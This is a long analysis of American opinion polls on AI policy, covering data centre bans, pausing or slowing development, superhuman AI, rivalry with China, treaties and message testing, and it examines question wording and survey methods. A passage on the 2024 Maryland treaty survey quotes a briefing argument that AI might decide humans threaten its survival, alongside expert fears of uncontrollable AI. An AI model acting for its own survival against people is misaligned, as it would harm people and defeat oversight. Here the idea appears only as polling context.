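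None of those guardrails would reduce a data centre's noise or electricity use, two of the concerns that Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy mentions in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). So it is a little surprising that offering them reduced support for the ban by a third. Perhaps some opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI, or perhaps the promise of rules reassures people whatever the rules cover.

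The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates the result by describing "majority support" for the data centre with guardrails, since 47% is only a plurality. The release also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept such a data centre. Those figures come from the question in which the only alternative was a data centre without guardrails, so respondents could refuse one only by answering "not sure". When they could refuse outright, Democrats split 44% to 44% and Republicans accepted by 54% to 29%.

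In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked whether people would support or oppose an AI data centre in their community, without offering an alternative. Nearly three-quarters were opposed, including 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, WSHU reports. The alternatives can't fully explain why this is higher than AIPI's 57%, because a data centre explicitly free of AI rules should, if anything, be less welcome than one respondents know nothing about. The gap may reflect that opposing a project is a weaker position than choosing to prohibit all such projects, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaign by the time of the Quinnipiac poll.

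### Stopping, slowing down and carrying on

In polls about the pace of AI development, support for stopping also depends a great deal on whether the poll offers slowing down as an answer.

Politico's September 2026 poll found that 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, 31% favoured continuing it, and 21% took neither side, according to Common Dreams. In the same month, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News and YouGov also found that Americans wanted to slow development down but not stop it.

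If opinion was the same in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls, and everyone who wanted to stop would also choose a pause, then 18 points of Politico's 48% (48 − 30) would come from people who preferred to slow down but didn't have that option. They would be a little under 40% of the 47% who chose to slow down in Quinnipiac's poll, so most people who want AI to slow down would not go as far as a pause. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples and wording. Quinnipiac's condition for ending a stop, that safety "can be evaluated", is also fairly easy to meet, since companies and governments already run safety evaluations. A stop that lasted until someone had proved AI safe could go on much longer and might have attracted fewer people.

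Several older polls did not offer stopping AI development as an option. In August 2023, AIPI and YouGov asked voters whether they preferred to slow AI development down or speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that means slower progress, or advance rapidly despite potential errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll that offered a choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the table, a dash means the poll did not report an option to stop.

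| Poll | Stop or pause | Slow down or be careful | Continue or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI and YouGov, 2023 (Vox) | – | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | – | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, 2025 | – | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Politico, 2026 (Common Dreams) | 48% | – | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | 30% | 47% | at most 23% |

The three large majorities in the middle column are weak evidence for any particular policy. Few people want errors, so the cautious answer to the Axios Harris question was easy to choose. People who want to halt AI for decades and people who want a few more weeks of testing would both have answered "slow down" or "be careful" in these polls.

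Other questions measure only whether people think the pace is wrong. AP-NORC found in September 2026 that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times. In an Ipsos poll in March, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). Quinnipiac's two cautious answers add up to 77%, more than either figure. One reason may be that at least two of Quinnipiac's four answers were cautious, compared with one of AP-NORC's three. People who are unsure may treat the range of answers as a hint about what is reasonable.

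Safety standards remain more popular than any change of pace. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. More people accept a slowdown as a result of safety standards than choose slowing down or stopping as a goal. This fits the ranking from AIPI's forced choices, although the Quinnipiac question offered no alternative policy.

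### What the Future of Life Institute's 64% contains

Conditions matter just as much in the survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. The institute publicised that 64% of adults wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people can control it safely. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes these people as "not bought in" to continued development under current conditions. Another 16% were "ambiguous", and the 16% who were "bought in" would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

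The 64% combines the 30% who said that superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. Before answering, respondents read a definition of superhuman AI (systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks) and rated reasons for and against developing it.

Adding the two groups together is reasonable if the question is whether companies should go ahead now, since both say no. For example, a government deciding whether to allow a superhuman system next month could combine them.

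But the two groups in that total could answer other questions differently. If researchers announced that they had solved the problem of control, the 34% might want companies to proceed, while the 30% would still want them to stop. The 34% may also disagree among themselves about what counts as confirmation. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the condition both as proof and as scientific agreement. These are different conditions, since scientists can agree on something without proving it, and may fail to agree for decades.

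The 34% who gave a conditional answer could also be counted on the other side. Adding them to the people who were ambiguous or bought in gives 66% who did not rule out superhuman AI. This figure is as accurate as the 64%, and a company could use it to suggest the opposite conclusion. Answers to the AI Policy Institute's question about whether states should regulate AI can also be grouped in two ways. Twenty percent would let states set their own rules, 16% would bar them from regulating, and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Someone who wanted a single national law could add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would not let states go on regulating after Congress had acted.

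The shares answering "never" and "not until it is safe" also change differently with the kind of AI in question. The survey asked separately about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe, for a total of 57%. For superhuman AI, the total is only 7 points higher, but "never" is 13 points higher and the conditional answer is 6 points lower. Many people evidently distinguish between the two kinds of AI. Bryson Gillette reports that 18% of those not bought in to superhuman AI were ambiguous or bought in to expert-level AI, about 12% of all adults.

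AIPI would probably classify the 34% as supporters of a ban, since its own "ban" would end once research had proved more powerful systems safe. None of AIPI's three policies was a permanent prohibition, so the 30% who said "never" favour something stricter than any of them, though only for superhuman AI. They also said what should happen, which is not quite the same as supporting a law to enforce it.

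In another question from the same survey, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe. This question covered advanced AI in general, not just superhuman AI. Respondents rated several approaches to AI development separately, as in the poll that found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill, so they did not have to choose between a pause and the other approaches. The two groups of 64% are not necessarily the same people, and could overlap by as little as 28% of the sample (64 + 64 − 100).

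Rating each approach separately lets people support policies that conflict. In the same set of questions, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. At least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both. They might have meant a pause first and slow development afterwards, or approved of anything that sounded careful. Among respondents who work in AI, presumably a small group, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was still their most popular approach. Most people find a pause acceptable, judging by the 64% who supported an immediate one, but the ratings don't measure how many would choose it over heavy regulation, which had even more support.

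## What happens when the question mentions China

A common argument against slowing AI down is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. President Donald Trump has used it to resist a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times. Support for caution tends to be lower in polls that mention this argument, although in most of them more people still favor caution than speed.

It is hard to say how much lower, because mentioning China can raise several separate worries. Some people don't want the United States to fall behind by restraining itself alone. Others would welcome limits on both countries but doubt that China would comply. A poll that asks about falling behind therefore can't show how people would respond to a treaty that also binds China.

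### What "falling behind" means in each poll

The December 2025 Fox News poll asked what the top priority of American AI policy should be. 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", and 80% chose careful development to address risks within the United States (Fox News, 2025). The second option didn't mention falling behind, so people could choose it without feeling they were giving up the American lead. Fox News reports that men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose speed, but most of them still chose careful development.

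A poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) mentioned a possible Chinese lead in AI as a risk of strict regulation. The pollster Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters online in March and asked which was the bigger risk. Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, while 33% chose strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development", and 23% were not sure. Among those who took a side, the more cautious answer won by 57% to 43%, a far smaller margin than in the Fox News poll. Judging which risk is bigger also differs from choosing a priority, but the warning about China probably explains much of the gap between the polls.

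The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about a similar trade-off in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

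Politico's September 2026 poll found less support for caution, although 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritised staying ahead of other countries.

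The table compares the key phrases. The Change Research and Politico phrases come from published accounts of the results, and the 2024 row comes from an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll.

| Poll | Key phrase | Stated cost of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024 (TIME) | "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | None | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for caution |
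| Change Research, March 2025 (Swartz) | American companies "less competitive globally" | Weaker companies | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | "a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | None | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | A possible Chinese lead | 43% see more risk in limited regulation, 33% in strict regulation |
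| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | "potentially ceding" the lead to China | A possible Chinese lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | "slow down and potentially fall behind" | A possible loss of the lead | Split |

People are most likely to favor caution when the question mentions no drawback. The difference between the Change Research and Politico results may depend more on what people would get in return for the risk of falling behind. Change Research offered stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, and other polls have found that safety standards are more popular than any change in the pace of development.

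None of these phrases describe what would happen if China led. A respondent might picture better Chinese chatbots or a decisive military advantage, and could reasonably accept the first but not the second. The words "might" and "potentially" also don't specify how likely the loss is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely can choose caution without being willing to give up much for it.

Most of the wordings also imply that the United States is ahead in AI, which few Americans believe. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. People who think China is ahead may find the threat of losing the lead meaningless, or they may take it as a warning about falling further behind.

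### Wanting both safety and the lead

When pollsters ask about safety and competition separately, many people want both. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation, and 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report. At least 50% of the sample must have given both answers (81 + 69 − 100). The answers are compatible, since someone can think competing with China is important and still put safety first.

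CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also that they want to slow development down. Both could happen only if China developed AI even more slowly. Some respondents may have wanted that, but others probably never compared their two answers. Swartz reports that Change Research, in its March 2025 survey, likewise found majorities for stricter rules at home, for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's AI development.

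The share of people who say American leadership in AI is important also depends on the response scale. In the RAND survey described above, 72% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center used verbal labels instead, and 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

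Age makes a bigger difference than party. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Rivalry can also be a reason to support restrictions. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they cared more about giving developers freedom to innovate or about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage". Voters chose the second goal by 71% to 17%. That answer included both American advantage and control of the technology, so voters didn't have to choose between them. Someone who cared only about keeping AI from enemies would have picked it too.

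In an AP-NORC interview, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the idea of a race with China, saying she didn't understand why the attitude had to be "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

### Asking the same people again

America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling project, tried to measure how much thinking about China changes people's views on AI development. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, it first asked respondents whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. They preferred limits by 66% to 19%. The project asked again after respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. This time, 50% wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

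The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17, which is a big effect if thinking about China caused all of it. The design can't establish that, because the same people answered both times. People who hear a question again after a discussion of China can guess that the pollster wants to know whether China matters, and some will change their answer to oblige. Others will stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the 14-point rise in support for speed.

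In a split-sample experiment, only a random half of the sample would read about China, and each person would answer once, so nobody could adjust a second answer to fit the first. The price is less precision. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error for the rise from 19% to 33% would be

margin = 1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 500 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 500)

or about 5.4 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice, only those who switch add to the uncertainty:

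margin = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

where a is the share who switch to speed, b is the share who switch away from it and n is the number of people. If 14% switched to speed and nobody switched away, the margin would be about 2.2 points. But a small margin doesn't help if part of the change comes from the repetition. The split-sample version would still have detected a 14-point effect easily.

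It seems the project also had people consider only one danger between the two questions. If they had also thought about the danger of two countries racing to build AI, some might have moved back towards supporting limits.

YouGov's 2018 survey for Zhang and Dafoe's report on American attitudes to AI included an experiment with both kinds of argument. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In one, a national security official argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

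Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsens the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some American advantages. The article about staying ahead had little effect on either rating. The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%.

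This result may be compatible with the one from America's New Majority Project, although the two seem to conflict. Everybody in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already seen the sentence about an arms race with China. If merely thinking about China makes people favour speed, it would have affected all the groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. The experiment was also about military AI, which people may want for different reasons than AI in general. It does show that an argument about the dangers of the race can change opinion, at least in the few minutes after people read it.

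Respondents mostly didn't treat investing and cooperating as opposites. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other and 0 would mean no linear relationship. People who read Musk's warning were more likely to see a conflict between the two.

### Whether China would comply

In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development. The share was 82% among Republicans, 75% among swing voters and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% of all respondents trusted it a great deal, compared with 16% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. Bogus respondents in online polls often claim to be young, so the 16% may well be too high.

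Opponents of a treaty can use this result to argue that the public would see it as naive, but distrust is also the usual reason treaties include inspectors. Pollsters asked whether people trusted the party to comply, not whether they would support a treaty with a way to catch it cheating.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a chance p that China would comply. The voter expects a gain G if both countries keep the agreement and a loss L if only the United States does. Compared with having no agreement, signing is worthwhile if

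p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If the loss when China cheats would be twice the gain when it complies, the voter should want at least a two-thirds chance that China complies. If inspectors could uncover cheating early enough to reduce the loss to half the gain, a one-third chance would be enough. A voter who puts the chance at 40% doesn't trust China in either case, but should reject the first agreement and accept the second.

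People seem to accept some treaties despite such doubts. Most respondents in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey backed the treaty against autonomous weapons, although most also found the argument that a ban could help enemies convincing. That treaty isn't specifically about China, so the result doesn't show whether inspections would satisfy people who distrust Beijing.

Americans in 2018 were unsure whether the United States and China could cooperate on AI problems. GovAI reports that the average chance they gave ranged from 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48% for making sure AI systems share human values. People often give answers near the middle of the scale, as these are, when they have no firm view.

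### Limits on both countries

The most useful question about a treaty would make American limits depend on Chinese ones, for example by asking whether people would accept a halt to more powerful AI in the United States if China also halted and inspectors could check both. No pollster seems to have published such a question. Without one, the split in Politico's poll isn't evidence that half the country would reject a treaty, because a treaty that worked would stop China from pulling ahead. The majority in Change Research's poll isn't evidence of support for a treaty either, since voters may accept stricter American rules but refuse to let foreigners have a say in them.

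In the AI Policy Institute's question about shared safety standards, the opponents' argument was that agreements would slow American AI while China carried on without restrictions. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one. A treaty that also bound China would largely answer that objection and probably win over some opponents. But it might also lose some supporters, because the argument for the standards was about coordinating with allies, and some people who like that idea may not want an agreement with Beijing.

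The cooperation statement in the 2018 experiment came closer. One of its examples was that the two countries could create and commit to common safety standards for AI, and it included the caveat that the United States might have to give up some advantages. Americans weakly agreed with it on average, according to GovAI. But another example was joint research between American and Chinese laboratories, so people may have agreed with that rather than with binding standards. In the 2026 ReThink Media poll described earlier, 85% preferred cooperating with China to winning the race, but the question didn't specify any limits.

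In the 2024 AIPI question that TIME reported, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI. This comes close to limits on all sides, but the United States would use its lead to impose them. A voter could support that because it keeps the United States ahead, and oppose a treaty between equals for the same reason.

Voters can divide almost evenly on international rules even when the question doesn't mention China. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They favoured coordination by 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The AIPI question a month later asked only whether people supported or opposed shared standards, without offering independent American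 rules as an alternative. This probably explains part of its more favourable result, since many people who would accept international rules may prefer national ones.

### Growing support for engagement with Beijing

Distrust of China may have declined since America's New Majority Project measured it. In the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, Americans gave China an average rating of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in August 2024 (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). That is still below the midpoint, and people can feel more warmly towards a country without trusting its government to keep a treaty.

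In the same survey, 57% wanted the United States to pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40% wanted it to actively limit the growth of China's power. Cooperation was preferred by 72% of liberal Democrats, 64% of moderate and conservative Democrats, and 57% of Republicans who don't identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. Among Republicans who do, 63% preferred limiting China's power.

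The recent growth seems to have come mainly from Republicans. An earlier survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 66% of Democrats favoured cooperation, 19 points more than in 2024, but only 33% of Republicans did. In 2026, MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans, and at most 37% of them chose cooperation. Using 57% for other Republicans, the share among all Republicans was at most about 45% (0.61 × 37 + 0.39 × 57). Support among Democrats had changed little.

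This makes it more plausible that an AI agreement with China could win support in both parties, but the question was about relations with the country in general. Someone who wants to limit China's power might still want an AI treaty, just as American governments signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while trying to contain it. Someone who favours engagement may be thinking of trade rather than AI.

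Engagement on AI can also mean much less than a treaty. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments proposed talks on reducing AI risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations or an arms-control-style deal. Many of the 57% might be satisfied with such an exchange.

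## Surveys that give arguments before asking

One sentence about China can lower support for limits on AI, and a public debate about a treaty would bring up many more arguments on both sides. Some pollsters try to anticipate such a debate by informing people before asking their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and a balanced set of arguments to learn what they would decide after considering the issue. Campaign researchers instead test many messages to find the ones that shift opinion most.

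### One proposal, step by step

The Maryland researchers call their method a policymaking simulation. Kull and colleagues write that respondents read a briefing, judge strongly worded arguments for and against a proposal, rate how acceptable the proposal is, and then make a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the whole text beforehand, and the researchers revised it in response.

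In a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, a random two-thirds considered the treaty on large-scale AI described earlier, with its shutdown requirement and inspectors. Their briefing included some experts' fear that highly autonomous AI programs could become uncontrollable, and others' view that this fear is unrealistic and without evidence (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). It also included a survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. It then described the treaty and compared it to those on nuclear and biochemical weapons.

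The survey then gave one argument on each side. The argument for the treaty was that the world is so connected that one country's AI problem could become everybody's, for example if hackers used AI to take down electrical grids or if AI decided that humans threatened its survival. The argument against was that private businesses develop most AI, so a global agency would gain sweeping authority to inspect private property, which would violate national sovereignty and invite abuse.

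Respondents then rated the treaty from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and finally said whether they favoured it.

| Response to the AI treaty, 2024 | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the argument for it convincing | 85% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Found the argument against it convincing | 58% | 62% | 54% | 61% |
| Rated it above "just tolerable" | 67% | 60% | 75% | 58% |
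| Favoured it in the end | 77% | 71% | 84% | 71% |

Since 77% of respondents favoured the treaty and 58% found the argument against it convincing, at least about 35% must have done both. Only 67% rated the treaty above 5, so at least one respondent in ten favoured it while considering it just tolerable or worse.

Respondents in these surveys seem to call arguments "convincing" readily. The newer survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included 26 arguments about various AI policies, 13 on each side, and majorities found each one convincing. Acquiescence probably contributed, and some people may call an argument convincing when they only mean it makes a fair point. The gap between the two sides, about 27 points for the AI treaty, is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

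### What people might think, not what they think now

The 77% estimates what voters might decide after spending a few minutes with a short, balanced case. It doesn't measure current opinion, because most voters have never read such a case. According to the Program for Public Consultation's press release *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the researchers supplied briefings and arguments so that respondents "fully understood issues around AI", but that is too much to expect from a few pages of text.

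We also can't tell how much the reading changed people's minds, because no comparison group answered the treaty question without it. Support might have been higher or lower than 77% beforehand. YouGov's 2023 experiment, described earlier, was too small to show how a counterargument affects support for a pause.

Earlier parts of the survey could also have influenced the result. Before they reached the treaty, respondents had considered government testing of AI, audits and a new federal agency, so they had already thought about how AI could cause harm. About half of those who considered the AI treaty, chosen at random, had also just read about the treaty against autonomous weapons, including an argument about swarms of drones killing thousands of civilians. Comparing them with the other half would show whether reading this raised support for the AI treaty. Each group had about 1,200 people,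 enough to detect a difference of about 4 points before allowing for weighting. The researchers published their data with Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so someone else could probably make the comparison.

A bigger limitation is that the opposing argument was about sovereignty and private property, and left out the objection that China would cheat or race ahead. The arguments against the weapons treaty did include a similar objection, that countries or terrorists who refused to sign, or who signed and cheated, would gain an advantage. The table shows how many people found each argument about that treaty convincing.

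| Argument about the weapons treaty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate without human control are too risky | 89% | 81% |
| For: nobody can know how they will behave in battle | 77% | 74% |
| Against: they are more accurate, and cheats would gain an advantage | 54% | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already protect civilians | 60% | 64% |

Both arguments for the treaty did worse in 2025 and both arguments against it did better, which fits the fall in support described earlier. Support fell most among independents, from 78% to 63%. Independents in the 2025 sample were much less likely than members of either party to have heard about recent developments in AI.

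A large majority supported the weapons treaty despite the warning about cheating. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, but people may be more willing to give up a type of weapon than a technology they expect to make their country richer.

### Blue Rose and the worker-or-company choice

A message test is typically a split-sample experiment in which only some of the respondents see the message before everyone answers the same question.

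Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm, combined ordinary poll questions with tests of this general kind. Its presentation *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) covers experiments with more than 1,000 videos on many topics. The firm scored each video by how much it increased support for Democrats, and found that populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics.

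With so many videos, the top video's measured effect will be partly due to chance. If none of 1,000 videos had any effect and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the best video would still appear to raise support by about three points. Chance affects the average for a whole topic less.

One poll question had respondents choose which of two priorities the government should put first. The first was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The second was to give companies incentives to keep innovating so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure. Trump voters chose it by 50% to 24%.

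The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies, called such questions false dichotomies in *Polling as Propaganda*. It argued that they assume workers can gain only if companies lose, while technology that raises productivity generally raises living standards over time. The objection is mostly right. A voter who expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys had no suitable answer, and the worker option also included health care and new jobs, which many people want regardless of AI. But when ITIF quotes the second option, it leaves out the part about outcompeting the rest of the world, which was that option's main attraction.

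The published evidence doesn't support ITIF's further argument that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy and then presented their agreement, 64%, as confirmation. The 64% comes from a December 2025 survey that also let respondents say things in America are mostly fair (26% did), and Blue Rose asked its questions about AI in separate surveys in January and March. ITIF quotes the language about a rigged system from the presentation's summary, which respondents presumably never saw. Still, Blue Rose doesn't show the order of its questions, so readers can't check what came just before the ones about AI.

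ITIF complains that Blue Rose buries an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) and emphasizes the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide. That slide also includes a question ITIF doesn't mention, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

ITIF's best objection is to a sample advertisement claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose gives no source for the projection, and ITIF says mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near it. ITIF calls the testing "optimizing disinformation". The test can't show how much the 75% claim contributed to the advertisement's effect, because the advertisement also promised guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. But scoring messages only by their effect favors false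 claims as readily as true ones, unless somebody checks the facts first.

Blue Rose says little about its methods. The presentation gives dates and sample sizes and describes the source of respondents as "online web panels". *Polling on AI usage* (2025), about a survey that the research group Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose, adds that the firm weighted that survey's answers to represent registered voters.

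The Maryland surveys presented the case against regulation more fairly than Blue Rose did. In the 2025 survey, the first argument against government testing of AI programs was that it would raise costs and hurt innovation. The sources for this argument include a comment by the Center for Data Innovation that is on ITIF's website. The argument convinced 60% of respondents, but 79% still favoured the testing. A large majority therefore supported regulation even in a more balanced survey, though ITIF has good reasons to distrust Blue Rose's question.

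### Extinction warnings compared with jobs and children

Message testing can also help people who want stronger AI policy decide what to emphasise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Seismic Foundation, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

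In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, but they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of the theme as the weakest "across all demographics" is an exaggeration.

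Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this applies to AI. They also cite Google searches, which rose sharply for "AI suicide" after news reports of teenagers' deaths but stayed very low for "AI extinction". Searches are a rough measure, because people can worry about a danger without looking it up.

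The ranking is useful to campaigners, but it only compares the six themes and doesn't show whether any of them would move people to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same to existential risk.

People also aren't good at predicting what will make them act. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests. The test also took place almost a year before Anthropic employees issued warnings in September 2026, and those warnings may have made extinction seem less remote.

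Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that it might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Supporters of a treaty face a further problem, because national governments could adopt all of these policies alone, and a parent who wants safer chatbots doesn't necessarily want foreign inspectors in American data centres.

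### Support for a treaty under an opposing campaign

A campaign against an AI treaty would be a harder test of public support than the Maryland survey, in which respondents read one paragraph from each side once. Opponents with more money than supporters could repeat their case for months. They could also use message testing to find the argument that moves the most voters, which may not be the one experts consider strongest.

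As a rough guide, the 2024 results suggest that such a campaign would have to lower support by 27 points to bring it down to 50%. Between 35% and 58% of respondents found the argument against the treaty convincing but favoured the treaty anyway. If only people who found the argument convincing could change their minds, opponents would have to win over between just under half and about three-quarters of this group. That would be difficult with the sovereignty argument, which these people had already read without turning against the treaty. A warning about China might be more persuasive, and could also sway people who didn't care about sovereignty.

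Blue Rose's and Seismic's results don't help estimate how much support a treaty would lose to advertisements opposing it. Blue Rose measured support for Democrats, Seismic measured which messages people found compelling, and neither asked about a treaty. Testing such advertisements could identify the message that reduces support the most right after people see it, but it would not show whether the loss lasts or whether the treaty's supporters could win people back.

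An experiment with four random groups would come closer to a real campaign. One group would see an advertisement for the treaty, another an advertisement against it, a third both, and the last neither. The researchers would ask everyone about the treaty immediately and again a few weeks later. None of these surveys did this. Even this experiment would leave out much of a real campaign, in which voters would also learn which politicians supported or opposed the treaty.

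## How party labels and political leaders move the answers

Democrats and Republicans largely agree that humans should stay in control of AI, but they differ over its pace. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, similar shares of both parties called human control a highly important goal for the government, while 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

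Neither question named a politician, but respondents' politics could still affect their answers. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and a Republican who knows this may be less willing to say that AI is moving too fast. Measuring how much a leader's position matters requires an experiment, and most of the relevant experiments are about taxes, trade and other policies rather than AI.

### Where the parties differ

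The gap between the parties can widen when a question is about working with other countries. In Fox News's May 2026 poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But Democrats were about 20 points more likely than Republicans to prefer coordinating with other countries on AI regulation over acting independently. The gap was smaller in two polls that did not offer independent American rules as an alternative. It was 13 points on the treaty in the University of Maryland's poll and 6 points on shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's.

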